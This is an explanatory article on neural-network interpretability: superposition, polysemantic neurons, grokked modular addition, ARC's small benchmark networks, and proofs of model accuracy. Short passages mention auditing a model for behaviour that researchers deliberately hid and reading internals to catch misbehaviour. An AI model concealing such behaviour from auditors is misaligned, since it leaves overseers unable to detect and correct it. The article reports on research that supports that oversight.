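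He also proved that, for any complexity level above roughly 1,000 bits, no one can prove within standard mathematics that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. This rules out proofs of very general predictive power, but not proofs about narrower behaviour, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks.

Even if a theorem showed that language models had to be complex, they wouldn't have to be unreadable. Legg's measure counts bits, and it gives the same value to a well-organised program and a scrambled one if both compute the same function. Cyc is a very long description, with thirty million assertions about things like horses, barns and parents, but a newcomer can still understand an assertion from any part of it.

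## Image and language neurons: does compression make networks unreadable?

Unlike Cyc's assertions, many neurons in trained networks make little sense on their own, because they seem to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that features have to share neurons because there are more features than neurons. If this is correct, compression itself makes networks hard to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputed superposition in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped find some of the best-known evidence for it, which he now thinks he and his colleagues misread.

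### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition could produce such a neuron. If a network has only two neurons to represent cats, cars and trees, at least one neuron has to help represent more than one of them. The choice of which features to combine may be arbitrary, since combining cats and trees might have worked just as well.

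However, a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose one neuron's value is cat + car and another's is cat − car, where each word stands for how strongly that feature is present. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and half the sum of the two neurons' values is exactly the value for cat. A neuron might also detect a single property that cats and cars share, such as a shape, even though a person looking at the pictures would see two meanings. Images that activate a neuron therefore can't establish that the network uses superposition.

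### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough for people to see exactly how they stored each feature. The input is a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 (absent) in a fixed share of inputs, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

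`h = W x`

`x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)`

W is a grid of weights with one column for each feature. Each column contains m numbers, which define a direction in m-dimensional space. The network multiplies each column by its feature's value and adds the results to get h. To recover the features, it multiplies h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped), which measures how far h points in each feature's direction. It then adds a constant from b to each result and applies ReLU.

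Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

`loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²`

The sum runs over all features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which represents how useful that feature would be to a real network.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignored the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Larger toy networks also arranged features in triangles and tetrahedrons, and a feature could switch abruptly from having its own dimension to sharing one. In a few simple cases, such as calculating absolute values, networks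 could also compute with features while they were in superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

A triangle is the easiest arrangement to check by hand. Give features A, B and C the directions

`A = (1, 0)`

`B = (−0.5, 0.87)`

`C = (−0.5, −0.87)`

These are 120 degrees apart. To find how far one direction points along another, multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers, and add. A along itself gives 1, and A along B gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The other pairs also give −0.5. This unwanted overlap is called interference. With b set to 0, the network rebuilds its input as follows:

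| Features present | h | A, B, C before ReLU | A, B, C after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes all of it. When A and B appear together, each lowers the other to 0.5, and ReLU doesn't correct this because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. When all three appear together, they cancel out.

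Sharing therefore costs something only when features coincide. Suppose the features are equally important and each appears independently with probability p, always with the value 1. If the network stored only A and B, it would make an error of 1 whenever C appeared, or p on average. The triangle's average error is

`3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3`

For p = 0.1, this comes to 0.0165, about a sixth of the 0.1 error from dropping C. For p = 0.01, it is about a sixty-sixth of the error from dropping C. But if each feature appears half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from dropping C. The triangle's advantage depends on ReLU. Without it, the triangle's error for p = 0.1 would be 0.165, worse than dropping C.

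The constants in b help with other shapes. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon overlap by +0.31, which ReLU alone would leave in place. A negative constant can cancel this overlap, though it also weakens the true signal.

Real networks have many more dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.016, so such a space could hold far more than 4,096 features, as long as few are present at once. Most features of images and text are rare. A moose, for example, appears in few photographs or sentences.

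### How sharing would hide the computation

The first number in h is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so no single label fits it. The connections are misleading too. Multiplying out the weights gives a connection of −0.5 from A to B, which exists only because the features share space. The features are independent, but someone who saw this connection might conclude that the network had learned that A makes B less likely.

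Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. When explaining the model's behaviour on a single example, a researcher can ignore connections between features that aren't present.

If networks are tangled in this way, researchers have to untangle them first. They usually train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the shared features, and study that network instead.

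The superposition account also assumes that features are directions that add up. In the triangle, doubling A's direction just means more of A. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions in real language models. He trained a single list of numbers that steered a model towards four different tasks when he added it to the model's internal activity at four different strengths. He also trained two lists that each steered the model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that treating features as directions often works well. Because he trained the lists to have these effects, his results don't show how often a network's own features behave this way, but they do show that we can't assume directions simply add.

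### InceptionV1 again

Neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were especially confusing, and almost none were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the old design had overloaded the later layers, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse.

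This is strong evidence against a lack of space as the cause, because the new network has no more space than the old one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, whereas a lack of space should have made them mix the most unrelated features. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. On this account, a compressed network loses detail but doesn't become harder to read.

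He also reinterprets the two best-known examples. The neuron for cats and cars apparently responds to a V shape that both share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). In the other example, a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car across those neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

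A shared shape is a plausible explanation, but people are good at finding something in common between almost any two pictures. A stronger test would be to predict whether new images activate the neuron, including images of V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

Cammarata proposes that neurons that really do respond to different things develop through a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns one pattern, then a related one, and then one related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

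A person could connect almost any two ideas with enough steps, so the best way to check whether a neuron's connections are real is to watch them form during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least readable neurons he could find. They too began by responding to some things and then expanded to related ones.

### How many jobs a language neuron has

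Earlier results for language models were discouraging. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. That year an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

His new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron in a current language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative. It calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate and the up value, and combines them:

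`activation = SiLU(gate) × up`

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that turns 3 into 2.86 and −3 into −0.14. If the gate is 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate is −3, the activation stays close to zero either way. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. The positive and negative poles therefore change the residual stream in opposite directions, and they can respond to different inputs.

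Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

These figures come from preliminary audits, which relied partly on an imperfect automated tool. For example, the tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* also had unrelated functions. In fact, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only earlier text.

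The percentages also depend on the cutoff for counting an activation. The *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the ship, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. With a cutoff of 5, the neuron responds only to the ship, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it responds to three related subjects.

The results also depend on whether the cutoff is a percentile. If a neuron responds to one token in every 10,000, the top 1% of its activations covers 100 of those tokens, and it hardly reacts to 99 of them. Cammarata prefers a cutoff based on activation strength. When he considered only strong activations in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Researchers also have to decide whether responding to an idiom and its translation counts as one job or two.

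He warns readers not to rely on a single score. He cares more about why two things share a neuron, because related jobs can be described together, but arbitrarily grouped ones have to be listed separately.

### The replies

The essay spread quickly. *Media Monitor* mentions one researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history and another who called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others were less impressed:

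- Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
- Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

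Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said he wasn't offering a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's first criticism was fair in October, when the essay was labelled a working hypothesis and its language-model figures were preliminary. Several groups published more systematic tests in November.

### Tests in November

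Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen groups to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, also matter most.

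Next, they traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that had far more effect than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions in two tests:

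- It had to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- It had to estimate a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the estimates, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions generalize beyond the examples they were based on.

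The first test is easier than it sounds because random text rarely resembles the text a neuron responds to. Passing it is also weak evidence that a description can identify rare events. If a neuron is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, a description that wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms. The second test is harder, and the missing 27% shows that a short description still leaves out part of what a neuron does, even when the neuron is strongly active.

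*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper, but it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

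Researchers have also found that they usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. Readable neurons can therefore store many more facts than there are neurons, because each fact can use a different combination. With 1,000 neurons, there are about 166 million combinations of three.

Another group, inneratom-ai (2026), got less favourable results in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated the first experiment by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still much higher than the 7.8% for Tigges and colleagues' model. But larger models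 have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So an explanation of one prediction may get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable.

### Where superposition might remain

Clean neurons wouldn't disprove the toy model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model near full capacity to have something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. She also cites work that split weights into components and found fewer active components than neurons in the neuron blocks.

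Her position fits the evidence well. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its residual stream has only 4,096 numbers at each position, so the tokens alone outnumber the dimensions. The toy model's compressed layer h also resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons, because ReLU is applied only after it. Compression could therefore make the residual stream hard to interpret even if the neurons that write to it and read from it are fairly clear.

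### Naming neurons and knowing the computation

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. The leap-year neuron's three inputs had clear labels. With weights of 1, −1 and 1, the neuron computes today's leap-year rule, but with weights of 1, 0 and 0 it would compute the Julian rule. Someone who knew only the labels couldn't tell which rule the neuron computes.

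Three weights are easy to read, but a model with 40 layers that needed 320 neurons in each would use 12,800 of them for a single token. A researcher would have to know how these neurons affect one another, and also what the attention heads do, which descriptions of neurons don't cover. Tigges and colleagues made a start by tracing the connections of individual neurons, but that is still far from explaining how the model writes a program or refuses a request. Hilton's exact figure is hard to assess because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model people understand.

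Average error is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model's error averages 2 bits per token, and a simplified version of it does 10 bits worse on one token in 10,000. The average rises by only 0.001 bits, or 0.05%, far below the 2.9% that these experiments allowed. Yet the model might do something dangerous on that one token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related point that part of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested.

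ARC is aiming for this more demanding kind of understanding. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure of the learned algorithm, even if that failure has never occurred in testing. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, and a list of neuron descriptions wouldn't be enough to produce the estimate.

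Neuron descriptions can be useful for less ambitious purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for different tasks. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing those neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. In another test, they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

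Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards such practical work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which helps explain why Nanda didn't see the essay as changing the big picture. Anthropic's team made a similar shift over the following year. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may need to read a model's internal activity to notice when something is going wrong.

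## Two arithmetic networks: one explained, one not

Because descriptions of single neurons leave so much unexplained, some researchers study networks small enough that a complete explanation should be possible, trained on functions that a programmer could write in a line or two. They already have the program and want to know how the weights do the same job. They have a good answer for a network that does modular addition, but not for one that finds the second-largest number in a list, even though it has only about a five-hundredth as many weights.

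### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. If the count starts again at 113 instead, the code is

`(a+b)%113`

This takes 72 bits. A table of all 12,769 sums of two numbers from 0 to 112 would take about 89,000.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of these sums. Its weights, about 226,000 of them at 16 bits each, take up 40 times as much space as the table, so the network had plenty of room to memorise the 3,800 or so sums it trained on. But it also learned to answer the other 70% almost perfectly, which means it must have found something more general than a list.

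It had learned to place numbers on a circle. Each number a gets an angle of k × a/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two angles wraps around in the same way as modular addition, because 113 steps always lead back to the start. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

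1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them:

`cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)`

`sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)`

3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score:

`cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)`

The correct answer scores 1, because the cosine of 0 is 1, and all others score lower. Step 2 has to multiply one input by another, which a weighted sum can't do. Attention can, because its weights depend on the input, and ReLU neurons can approximate a product. Step 3 is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so they can be weights.

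Take 70 + 60, which is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. With k = 14, the number 70 lies at 242 degrees and 60 at 156 degrees. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. Step 2 gives

`cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.79`

`sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) = 0.62`

This point lies at 38 degrees, exactly where 17 belongs, so 17 scores 1. However, 25 lies only 3 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network avoids such ties by using five frequencies and adding up their scores:

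| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33. (The table counts all frequencies equally, whereas the real network gives 42 and 52 about one and a half times as much weight as the others.)

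### Evidence from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

The best evidence comes from ablation, switching off part of a network to see what it contributes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error. The team then kept only the 40 wave components that belong to the five frequencies and deleted the other 12,729. The error fell by 70%, so the deleted components had been making the network slightly less accurate. In another test, removing only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and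 five sines raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

These tests support the explanation, because the network needs the parts that the explanation includes and performs better without the rest. The account of the individual neurons is less complete. Replacing the 433 neurons' values with the formulas raised the error by only 3%, but the other 79 neurons kept their actual values in that test.

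### Why the jump in accuracy came late

Early in training, the network answered every training sum correctly but did badly on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They deleted the five key frequencies from the output and measured how much this hurt performance on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes, the deletion did little damage because the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the damage steadily grew, which means the network increasingly relied on the circle. Its accuracy on new sums hardly changed, though, because the memorised answers were still interfering. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as noise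 that hampers the general algorithm. Accuracy on new sums jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost the memorised answers.

The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never switched from memorisation to the circle method. With more training data, the delay disappeared. So, unlike in Abudy and colleagues' experiments, these networks learned the general rule through ordinary training.

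Making these measurements requires knowing the final algorithm first. Even with that knowledge, the team could not predict when the jump would come.

### The same sum by other methods

Networks that learn modular addition don't all use the same method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use a few frequencies, whereas one-layer networks without attention use every frequency available, which would be 56 for this task. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits. The paper proposes one abstract algorithm that would cover all these cases. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add without relying on the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization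 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. An explanation of one network is therefore a good first guess about another, but researchers still have to check it against the second network.

Modular multiplication looked much harder to read. When researchers applied the usual Fourier transform, nearly every frequency appeared, and they suspected a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong tool. For a small example, take multiplication that starts again at 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

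| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 4, we can add their powers, which are 2 and 4 respectively. The powers start again at 6, so the sum is power 0, which stands for 1. This matches the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7. Because the powers wrap around, multiplication becomes addition on a circle. With a version of the Fourier transform based on these powers, the network again showed just a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups. The weights had not changed, so part of their apparent opacity came from the way people had looked at them.

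### The second-largest number

A line of Python can find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

`sorted(range(len(x)), key=lambda i: x[i])[-2]`

It sorts the positions by their values and takes the second-to-last. For the list 3, 8, 5 it returns 2, the position of the 5 counting from 0.

The same task appears in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that came out in January 2026. ARC offered them as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely, since a language model can easily do the same tasks. The networks for this task are recurrent, which means they read the list one number at a time and carry the values of d neurons forward:

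`new h = ReLU(W·h + v·x)`

Here x is the next number and h is the list of neuron values. The network has d weights in v, one per neuron, and d² in W, which connects every neuron to every neuron. At the end, it scores each of the n positions with a weighted sum of the d neuron values, which takes another nd weights. The total is d + d² + nd.

| Neurons (d) | List length (n) | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-made version |
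|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

ARC says it fully understands the network with 10 weights and more or less understands the one with 32. It put substantial effort into the one with 432 but failed to understand it fully.

### The network with ten weights

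In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The hand-made version of the smallest network works like this, with the old values of h1 and h2 on the right:

`h1 = ReLU(−h1 + h2 + x)`

`h2 = ReLU(h1 − h2 − x)`

`score for position 0 = h1 − h2`

`score for position 1 = h2 − h1`

Both neurons start at 0. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the first step sets h1 to 3 and leaves h2 at 0. The second step gives −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 for h1 and 3 − 0 − 5 = −2 for h2, which ReLU turns into 0. Position 0 scores 2 and position 1 scores −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

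The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are less tidy. ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores is a·x0 − b·x1, where a and b are positive constants. In four regions, a and b differ in a way that keeps the answer correct. In the other two, the network is exactly right only if a and b are equal, and they match to within one part in 2,048.

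The network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are close enough for this mismatch to matter. The share of such pairs can be calculated geometrically as 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

### Inside the network with 432 weights

Checking regions one by one won't work for the largest of the three networks, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs instead. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the others. If their weights are rounded, they compute

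`n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)`

`n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)`

For the numbers 3, 8 and 5, this gives:

| Input | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Together, the two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on them: neuron 7 computes how far the latest number is below the largest, and neurons 6 and 1 do almost the same but leave out one recent number. Leaving a number out is useful because it can reveal the second-largest. For example, removing 8 from the list 3, 8, 5 lowers the maximum to 5, while removing 3 or 5 doesn't change it. ARC's hand-made version computes all ten of these maxima.

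Most of the other eleven neurons have strong connections to many others, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the hand-made version. The errors from rounding also grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons.

One reader of ARC's post found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula's R² was 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), though it dropped to about 0.95 in some cases. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network scores 100% if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so most of its mistakes come from numbers that shouldn't matter. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy.

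A later comment explains how the network might remember positions. As it reads the list, its neuron values trace out a spiral, and the output weights convert the final angle into a position, like reading the time from the hand of a clock. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Keane also showed that once someone knows which neurons are active at each step, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation.

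That is real progress, and it resembles the circle in the addition network. But someone replied to ask whether the argument could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, with correlations calculated from the weights, and nobody in the discussion had supplied such an estimate.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC made that request because it defines explaining a trained network as producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the weights without trying examples. The calculation for the smallest network qualifies, but so would guessing 10% for a network that chooses among ten positions. That guess is a very poor estimate, so ARC needs a way to grade estimates.

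One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare it with random sampling. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists and counting the correct answers takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The result is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. ARC's estimate for the smallest network easily meets this standard, since sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to measure such a low error rate. The estimate for the 32-weight network roughly matches sampling. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough.

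ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable information about how the network came about. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calls the conjecture bold. If it is true, someone could work out how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that this idea could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

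So far, the clearest success is for networks that haven't learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a plain network of neurons with random weights. For a single neuron ReLU(x), with x drawn from a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average of 0.40 without sampling any inputs. ARC's method carries a similar calculation through every layer, tracking how the weights change the distribution of values. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes. But a random network has no algorithm to discover, and ARC is still working to extend the method to trained networks.

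### Counting surprises

Sampling is a practical benchmark, but it doesn't show when an explanation is complete. ARC uses surprise accounting to judge completeness. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 20 coin flips that all land heads, or 20 bits. Now suppose somebody shows that the answers must all be correct if three particular weights are positive, and checks that they are. Each check could have gone either way, so the three checks add 3 bits of surprise. The 20 correct answers are no longer surprising, so the total falls from 20 bits to 3.

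ARC's explanation of the ten-weight network adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each weight | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in two regions (11 bits each) | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

An explanation counts as full understanding if it uses no more bits in total than the number of bits of optimisation, which measures how much training had to narrow down the choice of weights. Nobody knows that number exactly, but ARC considers 40 plausible, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. An explanation that uses more bits than that still leaves some results of training as coincidences. Checking every region of a deep network would take more bits than its weights contain, so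 it wouldn't count as understanding even if every check succeeded.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some number. Running the addition network on all 12,769 sums would prove its exact accuracy without any knowledge of the circle. The question is how much shorter the proof becomes for someone who knows how the network works.

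Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have one attention head and no ordinary neurons, and the head copies whichever number it gives the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 40. But if the list is 49, 49, 49 and 50, then 50 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

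Knowing this, the researchers could skip most of the 16.8 million possible lists. They proved, for example, that the network must be right on 10, 50, 20, 30 if it is right on simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these three:

| Strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
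|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Use the network's division into separate parts | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use how those parts work | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely. Proofs that left fewer of these numbers unexplained tended to be shorter, but they guaranteed less because the explanation was only approximately true. The guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2% to 34.9% without a refinement that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary. The networks that best fitted the simplified description tended to have the best guarantees, so proofs can also test whether an explanation is faithful.

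### The objection that this asks too much

Gross and colleagues found a reason that such proofs may be infeasible for larger networks. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages, but in a proof they must assume the worst possible values. Suppose a network has 100 small errors of 0.01 that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum is typically about 0.1 because they mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a sum of 1. When Gross and colleagues bounded the errors in several grids of weights separately, the combined bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

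They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, someone could know everything worth knowing about how a network works and still be unable to prove much about it. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case. ARC's mechanistic estimates already do this, but they remain demanding. The 432-weight network gets 4.7% of lists wrong. If those mistakes come from many small imperfections, a person could explain its method well and still estimate its accuracy poorly.

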